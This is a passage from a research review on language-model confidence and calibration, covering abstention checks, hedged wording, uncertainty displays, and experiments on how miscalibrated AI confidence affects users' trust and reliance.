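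Steering requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. A vector computed from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on trivia and general knowledge questions, though the effect varied by model. Steering moved Llama's average confidence on TriviaQA between 6% and 77%, but Qwen's only between 53% and 64%. Miao and Ungar measured the improvement in calibration only on mathematics, so their results don't show whether the probe would choose the right setting for other questions. A provider with access to the activations could also display the probe's prediction directly, so steering is useful mainly when the model has to express the confidence in its text.

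### Declining to answer

A model can also use its confidence to decline questions it would probably get wrong. This requires a threshold and a confidence signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested a simple version with leading models of late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA twice and judged whether its two answers to each question agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined to answer. The method needs no access to the model's internals. The shares below are calculated from the published scores.

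| Without → with the agreement check | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 55% → 63% |

In every case, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones. But it also lowered accuracy as leaderboards usually count it, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason not to use it. This is more direct evidence for the argument about grading than the history of GPT-4, because here a known remedy for false answers lost points under the usual rules.

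Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question. The models declined more often when the stated penalty for a wrong answer was higher. With a penalty of 1 point, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with a penalty of 3 or 9 points, the models still declined far too rarely. Without the agreement check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

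When the question stated the rule, the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, Kalai and colleagues changed the method so that the model chose the better of its two answers and never declined, so the improvement there shows the value of a second attempt rather than of declining. No experiment has yet shown that developers would build less overconfident models if the main leaderboards adopted such rules. Kalai and colleagues also note that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model that follows a stated threshold might still misjudge the stakes in an ordinary conversation.

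Whether a model also declines appropriately on other tasks depends on the confidence signal it uses. The agreement check misses mistakes that a model makes consistently, and this experiment covered only one kind of question. Training a model to reason doesn't reliably help. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test on unanswerable questions, in which such training often made models worse at declining.

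### The commercial objection

In a 2025 essay for The Conversation, Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argues that developers may not want models to express uncertainty, even if they can make them do so. Xing thinks users want confident answers to any question and would be disappointed by a chatbot that expressed uncertainty. Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* summarises the essay as saying that users could quickly become frustrated and move on if ChatGPT said it didn't know the answer just 30% of the time. Xing also argues that estimating uncertainty takes much more computing than guessing. Cheaper energy and better chips may make it affordable, but it would still cost more.

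OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 preprint, states that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. This is a technical point, but Xing's objection is about what companies can afford to sell. United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts* comes closer to answering that objection by presenting confidence thresholds as a way for companies to balance helpfulness against accuracy. A company could set a low threshold for casual questions and a high one for medical advice, so it wouldn't have to choose between a chatbot that always answers and one that often refuses.

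A model can also express uncertainty without refusing to answer. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking a question in return. If a birthday is uncertain, the model could answer "sometime in autumn" instead of inventing a date. Users are less likely to leave if they still get something useful, though that depends on how they react to hedged answers, which the next section covers.

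The evidence is mixed on how much extra computation confidence estimates require. The agreement check requires two answers and a comparison for every question, which supports Xing. But RLCR without the written analysis used 113 tokens per response, only 23% more than the model trained solely for correct answers, and cut the ECE on the training task from 0.37 to 0.09. Once trained, a model can therefore produce a confidence number with little extra computation, at least on familiar tasks.

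No count of departing customers supports the prediction that users would leave, and the 30% figure describes an imagined chatbot. OpenAI did release a GPT-5 model that declined 52% of the questions in the company's test, but those questions were hard. Everyday questions are usually much easier and the model would decline far fewer of them, so its release doesn't show how customers respond to a chatbot that often declines. A direct test would randomly assign users to a chatbot that admits doubt or to one that always answers, and count how many in each group were still using it months later.

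## Showing a model's confidence to people

A well-calibrated model can still mislead its users, because they see its prose but not its probabilities. Suppose a model is internally 95% confident in one answer and 55% confident in another, and both figures are accurate. If both answers begin "The answer is" and continue with fluent reasons, a reader can't tell that the second has a 45% chance of being wrong.

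### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much information about a model's confidence reaches the reader. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answer and explanation for every question. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence. Two older models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered trivia questions.

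In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations in the models' usual style. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, people who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better than the rest at judging the answers.

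On the multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the models were right more often than they were. This comparison is harder to interpret for GPT-4o mini because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions evenly from all levels of the model's internal confidence, which brought in many hard ones. GPT-4o mini got 63% right, compared with 85% on a larger sample of trivia questions, so a participant who expected its usual performance would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the low AUROC in the same way, because AUROC doesn't depend on the general level of the estimates.

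In the second experiment, 179 other people read answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The median lengths of GPT-3.5's answers were 115, 34 and 9 words, respectively. Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

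Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers process explanations shallowly and treat length as a sign of quality. Training on human preferences could make this worse, since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

### Matching the wording to internal confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, they used "I am not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "I am somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "I am sure" above 75%.

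| Whose confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, internal | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| Its readers, usual → matched wording | 0.264 → 0.150 | 0.589 → 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, internal | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| Its readers, usual → matched wording | 0.291 → 0.225 | 0.602 → 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, internal | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| Its readers, usual → matched wording | 0.165 → 0.111 | 0.593 → 0.689 |

Matching narrowed both gaps for all three models. GPT-4o mini's readers became better calibrated than the model, whose internal confidence was too low on these questions.

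However, no participant used a system with matched wording. Everyone saw wording unrelated to the model's confidence, and Steyvers and colleagues afterwards kept only the ratings where the two happened to fit the rule. They also chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, which is a little over half of the improvement in the table. Still, people who used a matched system for weeks might benefit more, because they could learn that its hedges were informative.

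Asking a model to sound unsure can also change its reasoning. On one physics question, GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen A, but its short "not sure" explanation concluded that the answer was D. Some of the readers' doubt may therefore have come from bad arguments rather than the hedge. A further experiment with 81 people reduced this problem by having the models rewrite their original explanations in a more or less confident tone, and the results were similar.

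In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves after reading the model's explanation. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Matching the explanation's wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates of when the model was right, but it did not improve their own answers.

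If a calibrated model has 40% confidence in its answer to a four-option question, the other three options share the remaining 60%, or 20% each on average, so a reader who knows nothing about the subject should still choose the model's answer. Knowing that the answer is doubtful improves this reader's decision only if they can look elsewhere, ask someone, or put the decision off.

### Expressing doubt in words

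In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the internet. One group worked without AI, while the others also saw answers from a fictional search engine. These answers were adapted from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot, and four were right and four wrong.

Kim and colleagues showed one group the answers unchanged. For two other groups, they began half of the answers with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). They placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

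| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right answers | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges reduced people's reliance on the AI and raised their accuracy. The differences between impersonal hedges and no hedges were not statistically significant. The group without AI did best, but the system was wrong half the time, so this result may not apply to more accurate systems.

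Random hedges made people more accurate because people who doubted an answer checked other sources, and checking helps most when the answer is wrong. With first-person hedges, participants used their own internet searches for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A hedge on a wrong answer raised the share of participants who got the question right from 44% to 52%, while a hedge on a right answer lowered it only from 92% to 89%.

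These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much better calibration would help. If the model hedged all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, and people reacted to each hedge as they did in the experiment, accuracy would rise by about 3 percentage points with first-person hedges and 7 with impersonal ones. The gain could be larger once people noticed that the hedges were reliable.

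Kim and colleagues measured trust as well as reliance, and found that first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system but hardly changed their ratings of its competence and honesty (3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.90 without hedges). The participants' explanations may show why first-person and impersonal hedges had different effects. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources.

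A hesitant sentence about the reasoning can make people less likely to accept an answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people factual answers with step-by-step reasoning and varied one sentence at the end. Participants accepted 96% of the answers when that sentence was confident, 91% when it was absent, and 84% when it was hesitant. An error in the reasoning had a slightly smaller effect, lowering acceptance from 94% to 86%. Trust ratings moved in the same direction. In the paper's example, the answer was correct even when the reasoning was flawed, so hesitant wording may have led people to reject correct answers.

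### One score, a map or coloured words

A long answer may be reliable in some places and doubtful in others, which a single hedge can't show. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail in an experiment that closely followed the design of Kim and colleagues. Their 192 participants, most of whom had a university degree, answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of these displays:

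- a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a map of the reasoning, with a score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it
- the answer with its words shaded red, darker where the model had given a word a lower probability

The shaded words raised participants' agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose about equally for right answers (83% to 89%) and wrong ones (52% to 57%), so participants did not become more selective about when to rely on the model. Token probabilities partly reflect uncertainty about wording, and a false statement can consist entirely of likely words. Participants may have taken the unshaded parts as verified.

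The map did not change agreement, but people who saw it clicked on fewer links and made fewer searches. They seem to have used the map instead of checking the facts elsewhere. The size of the drop is unclear because the paper gives conflicting figures for clicks and searches. The single score did not significantly change agreement or checking. Both the score and the map made participants less confident in their own answers.

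Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, and none of the displays improved it or changed the trust ratings participants gave at the end. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the model's uncertainty estimates without calibrating them, and some participants noticed that the scores didn't match the quality of the answers. The bar and the map showed scores that the model generated as text, while the shading used token probabilities. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a display's level of detail from the effect of the source of its scores.

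### Highlighting or removing doubtful passages

Better scores might make highlighting more useful. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighting on 208 IBM employees, using scores that showed how well each part of an answer matched a reliable source. Participants rated a plain answer that contained many errors, then the same answer with six kinds of marking. On a seven-point scale, trust in the system rose from 2.6 to between 3.2 and 3.6 in the first experiment, and from 2.8 to at most 3.7 in the second. Participants most liked the marking that gave every phrase a colour from red to green.

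The higher ratings with colours may be reasonable, even though the answer was equally wrong without them. A system that marks its errors is more useful than one that doesn't, and the ratings stayed below the middle of the scale. Do and colleagues also note that people who had thought the plain answer accurate lowered their trust after seeing the colours, while the others raised it. This is weak evidence that the colours improved the calibration of trust, because people with extreme first ratings tend to move toward the middle the second time, and only 17 and 13 people in the two experiments had thought the plain answer accurate. The experiments didn't measure reliance.

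In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared highlighting errors with removing them. They gave 148 employees of their company short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the individual facts were wrong. Participants then judged whether a statement about the biography's subject was correct, and could consult a Wikipedia link.

| Treatment of the wrong facts | Trust in the system (1–5) | Correct judgments |
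|---|---|---|
| No marking | 3.22 | 78% |
| Highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Left unmarked, with the correct facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| Removed and replaced by "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% |
| Rewritten in vague terms | 3.87 | 90% |

In the vague version, "moving to Paris in 1950" might become "moving to another country in the 1950s". Participants who saw the errors removed or made vague trusted the system more than those in any other condition, and made better judgments than those who saw the errors highlighted. Highlighting the errors did worse than leaving them unmarked, but the difference was not statistically significant with about 30 people in each group.

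The extra trust was largely warranted because the text was more accurate. But human fact-checkers had identified every error, which no deployed system can do. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the false facts and wrongly removes 10% of the true ones. About 15% of the facts left in these biographies would then be false, with nothing to warn the reader. Removal works well only if the detector is good at telling true facts from false ones, and readers can't correct its mistakes because they never see what it removed.

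### A chatbot that is about 75% reliable

In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt (2025) found that giving people information about a chatbot's uncertainty had little effect on trust. They showed 606 Dutch adults a two-minute video in which an emergency worker asks a chatbot about a burning building. One group learned nothing about the chatbot's reliability. The second learned that it was about 75% correct. The third learned the same and also saw colours in the chatbot's messages, dark blue for information that was about 75% certain and light blue for about 25%. Within each group, the chatbot used human-like language for some viewers and machine-like language for others.

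Average trust on a seven-point scale was about 4.95 without reliability information, 4.7 with the general figure and 4.8 with the colours. In the main test, which combined trust with four other ratings, neither the reliability information nor the style of language had a significant effect. For trust alone, Kellij and Kerstholt report a p-value of 0.072, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but their published test statistic, F(2, 603) = 3.14, corresponds to 0.044, so the effect may be just significant. It is small in either case, and if anything the reliability information lowered trust.

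The reliability information may have had little effect because people learned almost nothing new from it. Without it, participants already guessed that the chatbot was about 69% reliable. Many also overlooked it, and only 51% of the second group and 62% of the third remembered receiving any. The participants watched somebody else use the chatbot and never learned whether the chatbot's information was right. The experiment measured self-reported trust and what people thought they would do next, but not whether they relied on the chatbot.

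### Readers who cannot see the image

Blind people increasingly use vision-language models to describe photographs, packaging and their surroundings. Unlike sighted users, they usually can't compare the description with the picture, so the model's wording has much more influence on what they believe.

Researchers saw people trust automatic image captions too much before today's vision-language models existed. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues observed six blind or visually impaired people using such captions. The participants trusted the captions a great deal, and when a caption didn't fit the rest of a post, they filled in details to reconcile the two instead of suspecting an error. In an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people, captions that stressed the chance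 of error made participants more likely to blame the caption for such a mismatch.

Newer models write longer and more fluent descriptions, which can hide a small mistake such as one wrong number on a chart. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) cites earlier research showing that blind users find these models' fluent but wrong answers more plausible than sighted evaluators do. In one earlier test of object detection, blind users identified only about half of the errors.

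Blind users trust AI selectively. In a diary study described in *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), participants rated an image-description app an average of 3.75 out of 5 for trust and 4.15 for satisfaction. Participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) relied on AI for everyday convenience but were more careful with medicines. But when the AI made a mistake on a low-stakes task, they often blamed themselves for holding the camera badly or for poor lighting.

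Blind users may sometimes be right about the lighting, but the model should still warn them when a photograph is too dark. In Ferdous's test, a small model's stated confidence barely changed in severe darkness, although most of its answers were wrong. A warning about the darkness would help a blind user more than a confidence percentage, because they would know to take another photograph.

Colour highlighting and heatmaps are no use to someone who can't see them. One alternative is to present several descriptions of the same image and point out where they differ, as *Surfacing Variations* does. Like any check based on repeated samples, this misses errors that the model makes every time. Another alternative is to let people explore the image by touch. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of blind people who make 3D models, cites an earlier experiment in which blind participants became more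 sceptical of AI errors when they explored images in layers by touch than when they read captions.

### Choices for a designer

Designers can't assume that a display that raises trust also improves decisions, or the reverse. The experiments above measured different things:

| Experiment | Display | Self-reported trust | Reliance and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Wording matched to confidence | Not measured | Better estimates of accuracy, same answers |
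| Kim and colleagues | First-person hedges | Less willing to use the system | Less agreement, more right answers |
| Sun and colleagues | Hesitant sentence | Lower | Fewer accepted answers |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Score, map or shaded words | No clear change | More agreement with shaded words, less checking with the map, same accuracy |
| Do and colleagues | Coloured phrases or words | Higher | Not measured |
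| Do and Geyer | Errors removed or blurred | Higher | Better judgments than with highlighted errors |
| Kellij and Kerstholt | General figure, with or without colours | Little or no change | Not measured |

Designers first have to decide whether to show that an answer is uncertain when the user can do nothing about it. A hedge is most useful next to a working link, a search box or a suggestion to ask a pharmacist.

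The evidence for reducing harmful reliance is strongest for first-person hedges, but they also made people less willing to use the system. A company worried about losing customers might therefore prefer impersonal hedges, whose benefit is less certain. First-person hedges are easier to defend for medical questions.

None of these experiments directly compared words with numbers for expressing confidence in a whole answer. Words are easier to fit into a conversation but less precise. People often misread numbers, and too many make an answer harder to check. In the second experiment by Do and colleagues, putting a score on every word lowered the rating for ease of checking from 4.8 to 3.6 out of 7. The later section on labels tested on 5,151 adults covers what people think a confidence label means.

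Participants preferred colours on whole phrases, but shading words by token probability increased agreement with wrong answers. One score for the whole answer is safer until a developer has shown that its scores separate true claims from false ones within an answer. Developers should also show this before they automatically remove doubtful passages.

The length of an explanation is the easiest thing to change. Shorter explanations give readers less unwarranted confidence, and participants in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were no worse at spotting errors when they saw no explanation. Those participants knew little about the subjects, though. An expert who can follow the argument may need the full explanation to find the mistake, so a short answer with the reasoning one click away is a reasonable default.

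## Testing what miscalibration does to users' trust

Most experiments on confidence displays vary how an AI's confidence is shown. To test the effect of calibration, researchers have to vary how well that confidence matches the accuracy of the answers, then measure trust. Three experiments published between 2023 and 2026 did this, and their results seem to conflict. Miscalibration lowered trust in a betting game. In a photo-recognition task, trust stayed the same until the researchers told people about the miscalibration. People solving logic puzzles rated the AI based much more on how confident it sounded than on whether that confidence was justified.

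### Confident errors in a betting game

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play 60 rounds of a betting game. In each round, participants saw a question, an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. They then learned whether the AI had been right and how much they had won or lost. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers, and the AI's confidence was almost their only clue.

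A simple program played the part of the AI. In normal rounds it was right 70% of the time and showed a random confidence of 45 to 85% when right and 20 to 55% when wrong. A control group of 39 people saw only normal rounds. Another 30 people saw ten normal rounds, then five wrong answers with 70 to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal rounds.

The average bet was about 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents in the group that saw the confident errors. The control group judged 89% of the answers correctly, compared with 78% in the other group. These figures compare different people, but an analysis of each person's bets before and after the errors also found a drop, of 1.4 cents.

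Other groups of 27 to 39 people saw between one and nine confident errors, always starting in round 11:

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to round 40 | Average bet, after round 40 | Correct judgments, up to round 40 | Correct judgments, after round 40 | Earnings from round 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
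| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

A single error had no statistically significant effect on each person's bets, but three errors lowered them by 0.8 cents. More than five errors did not lower bets further, but did lower earnings further. The figures up to round 40 may include the planted errors, which most people misjudged, so the last 20 rounds better show lasting effects. By then, the group with five errors had relearned to judge the AI's answers almost as well as the control group, but still bet 1.5 cents less.

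This caution cost participants money, because someone who judges 90% of answers correctly earns the most, on average, by betting the full 10 cents every time. Participants couldn't know that the AI's bad spell was over, so smaller bets were reasonable at first, but they were harder to justify after 25 to 45 normal rounds.

The distrust also spread to other kinds of questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues gave 62 people a mix of trivia and maths questions and planted confident errors in only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type with errors and 0.53 cents on the other. In Lee and See's terms, trust had limited specificity, because errors in one function lowered trust in another.

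Errors at another point in the game might have had a different effect. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people an image classifier that made at most one error in 14 images. Participants' trust depended on when the error came and how serious it was, as well as on accuracy.

### What the bets measured

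Dhuliawala and colleagues use the size of the bet as a measure of trust, but participants could also bet that the AI was wrong. Someone who saw an answer with 20% confidence and bet 10 cents that it was wrong would count as trusting the AI a great deal. The bets therefore measure how much people trusted their own reading of the AI's confidence rather than its answers.

The normal rounds were also badly calibrated, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call them calibrated. By the program's rules, every answer above 55% confidence is right, every answer below 45% is wrong, and about two thirds of those in between are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) of such rounds is about 0.27, nearly twice that of the overconfident model in the earlier example of 100 answers. But their AUROC is 0.96. A player who accepted every answer above 45% confidence and rejected the rest would judge about 91%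 of all answers correctly, and the control group did almost exactly as well.

The planted errors improved calibration for answers with 70 to 85% confidence. These answers are always right in normal rounds, but about 85% of them are right over a whole game with five planted errors, which is closer to the stated confidence. Dhuliawala and colleagues report an ECE of around 0.29 for both the control group and the groups with confident errors (their appendix prints these values as percentages). However, the errors worsened discrimination. By the program's rules, they lower the AUROC over the whole game from 0.96 to about 0.76.

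The experiment is therefore good evidence that people lose trust when confident answers turn out to be wrong, but weak evidence about calibration in the strict sense. A developer could lower a model's ECE without removing the kind of confident errors that made these participants cautious.

### Confidence ten points too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) came closer to changing calibration alone. Their participants decided whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Its confidence on individual photographs varied by up to 15 points around that average.

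Participants classified each photograph, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. They rated their trust in the AI after ten practice photographs, then classified 30 more. People working alone got about 65% of the photographs right, so the AI was only slightly more accurate than they were and each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

Li and colleagues ran two experiments with 126 people each, 42 per group. In the first, participants never learned which answers were right. In the second, they got what the paper calls trust calibration support. Before the practice photographs, they read a statement that said the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated and explained the term. During practice they learned whether each of their final answers was right, and at the end they saw the AI's accuracy. Neither experiment gave feedback on the last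 30 photographs.

| Average confidence of the AI (no support → support) | Recognized the miscalibration | Trust in the AI's overall capability (1–7) | Switched to the AI's answer | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 29% → 76% | 4.93 → 4.28 | 40% → 45% | 6.5 → 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | – | 5.19 → 4.91 | 57% → 59% | 11.9 → 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 26% → 74% | 5.22 → 4.21 | 70% → 46% | 7.2 → 8.0 |

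Without support, most people thought the AI's confidence was about right, whichever version they had used. Only 26 to 29% recognized the miscalibration, which is no better than guessing among the three options they were given. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but behaviour did. People switched to the overconfident AI's answers more often, including its wrong ones, and to the underconfident AI's answers less often. Both groups gained less from the AI than the group with the calibrated version.

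The participants' failure to notice is unsurprising because they had seen only ten photographs. Even someone who knew every correct answer would need about 80 to distinguish a ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy from chance. For the same reason, the feedback probably contributed little to the improvement in the second experiment. Participants had read a statement identifying the AI's fault, and a quarter of them still gave the wrong answer when asked about it.

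With support, trust in both miscalibrated versions fell. Lower trust in their confidence scores was warranted, but participants also lost trust in the accuracy of the answers, which was 70% in every group. Trust in the accuracy of the underconfident AI's answers fell from 4.99 to 4.42, which is especially odd because its statement gave the example of an AI that claims 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge AI by social rules, so overconfidence seems like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill. The labels may have sounded like general criticism of the product.

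The support didn't significantly improve results either. People who knew that the AI was overconfident accepted fewer of its wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones. They seem to have discounted the AI as a whole, when ideally they would have subtracted ten points from its confidence and continued to use it.

Telling people that the AI was well calibrated did not raise trust. Ratings for the calibrated version were slightly lower with support than without it, though the difference was not significant. Trust in the other two versions did fall once people knew they were miscalibrated. The comparison between the two experiments needs some caution because Li and colleagues ran them separately and did not randomly assign people between them.

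### Logic puzzles and rated usefulness

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues reported a much larger effect on performance in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026). They gave 184 adults 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and kept or changed their answer. They also rated the advice's usefulness from 1 to 4. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had got about 26% right.

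Eight pieces of advice had what Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated confidence, seven had miscalibrated confidence, and five had medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated advice and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated advice. High confidence led more people to give up a correct answer when the advice was wrong, and low confidence led most people who had started with a wrong answer to keep it when the advice was right.

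These results depend on an unusual definition of calibration. Fregosi and colleagues call advice calibrated when it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated when it is wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. But a perfectly calibrated AI that gives 100 answers with 80% confidence gets about 20 of them wrong. If the AI labelled that confidence "high", all 20 would be miscalibrated under this definition.

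The definition therefore mixes calibration with discrimination. Confidence perfectly separates right from wrong advice on the calibrated puzzles (AUROC 1), but ranks all wrong advice above all right advice on the miscalibrated ones (AUROC 0). No real correction could change AUROC that much, and temperature scaling would not change it at all. The 18-point gap shows how much people gain when confidence points to the right answers instead of the wrong ones, but it is little evidence of how much they would gain from a lower ECE.

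The two kinds of advice also came with different puzzles, always in the same order, so differences in difficulty or learning may have contributed to the gap.

The ratings are more relevant to trust, though usefulness is only a rough substitute for it:

| Advice | Average usefulness (1–4) |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 2.48 |
| Medium confidence | 2.24 |
| Low confidence | 1.87 |
| Calibrated | 2.21 |
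| Miscalibrated | 2.09 |

The difference between high and low confidence was 0.61 points, five times the difference between calibrated and miscalibrated advice. So advice that raised accuracy by 20 points seemed hardly more useful than advice that raised it by 2.

Fregosi and colleagues think that participants may have sensed when confidence and correctness did not match. At least part of the small difference has a simpler explanation. People rated confident advice higher, so if the calibrated puzzles included a larger share of it, their average rating would be higher even if nobody sensed a mismatch. A share 20 percentage points larger would produce the whole difference.

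### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Confident errors seem to damage trust more than unconfident correct answers do. Dhuliawala and colleagues had another 40 people play the betting game with five correct answers shown with only 10 to 40% confidence. These players then bet less than the control group, but more than the group that had seen five confident errors. The two miscalibrated groups differed much less in earnings. After the planted rounds, the control group earned 5.2 cents per round, the group that had seen underconfident answers earned 4.2 cents, and the group that had seen confident errors earned 4.0 cents.

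This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because the planted rounds also changed the AI's accuracy. By round 15, an AI with five confident errors had been right about 47% of the time on average, and one with five underconfident correct answers about 80%. People may have lost more trust in the overconfident AI partly because it was wrong more often. A fairer test would include a group that saw the AI make five extra errors with low confidence.

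Li and colleagues held the AI's accuracy constant and found no such asymmetry. After people learned about the miscalibration, they rated their trust in the AI's overall capability at 4.21 for the overconfident version and 4.28 for the underconfident one. Both kinds of miscalibration also lowered people's accuracy by about five points compared with the calibrated AI. Underconfidence did harm in the puzzle experiment as well, because people ignored good advice.

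Overconfidence seems to benefit the provider in some ways without reducing trust, as long as users don't discover it. People using the overconfident AI in the photo task trusted it as much as the calibrated one and switched to its answers more often, and the puzzle solvers found confident advice more useful. Correcting an overconfident product could therefore lower its use and ratings while making its users more accurate. Correcting an underconfident product, by contrast, should increase both use and accuracy.

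### Does feedback explain the different results?

Feedback may explain why trust fell in some of these experiments and not in others. Players in the betting game learned after every round whether the AI had been right, and their bets fell. In the photo task, trust fell only in the experiment with feedback and disclosure. Fregosi and colleagues do not mention giving participants feedback, and their participants' ratings mostly followed the AI's apparent confidence.

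The experiments differ in other ways, though. In the betting game, the planted answers were all wrong but averaged 85% confidence, while the photo task involved a gap of ten points. One experiment measured bets, another trust ratings, and another usefulness. Li and colleagues also combined feedback with a statement about the AI's fault, so their results can't show which of the two lowered trust.

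Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) assigned feedback at random in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their main test of feedback, 420 students answered two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then received advice on five of them. Some students had a conversation of up to five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer, while others saw only a one-line hint. On the first four questions, the assistant was either always right or always wrong, and half of the students learned the correct answer after each question.

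The fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students adopted it:

| Advice | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
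| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When students received feedback, the assistant's record greatly affected how readily they followed it. Without feedback, they followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row about as readily as one that had been right every time; the difference between 38 and 48% is not statistically significant. Hints produced the same pattern at lower rates, so the effect does not depend on conversation. This matters when comparing these results with the other experiments, in which the AI gave its answer and confidence without arguing for them.

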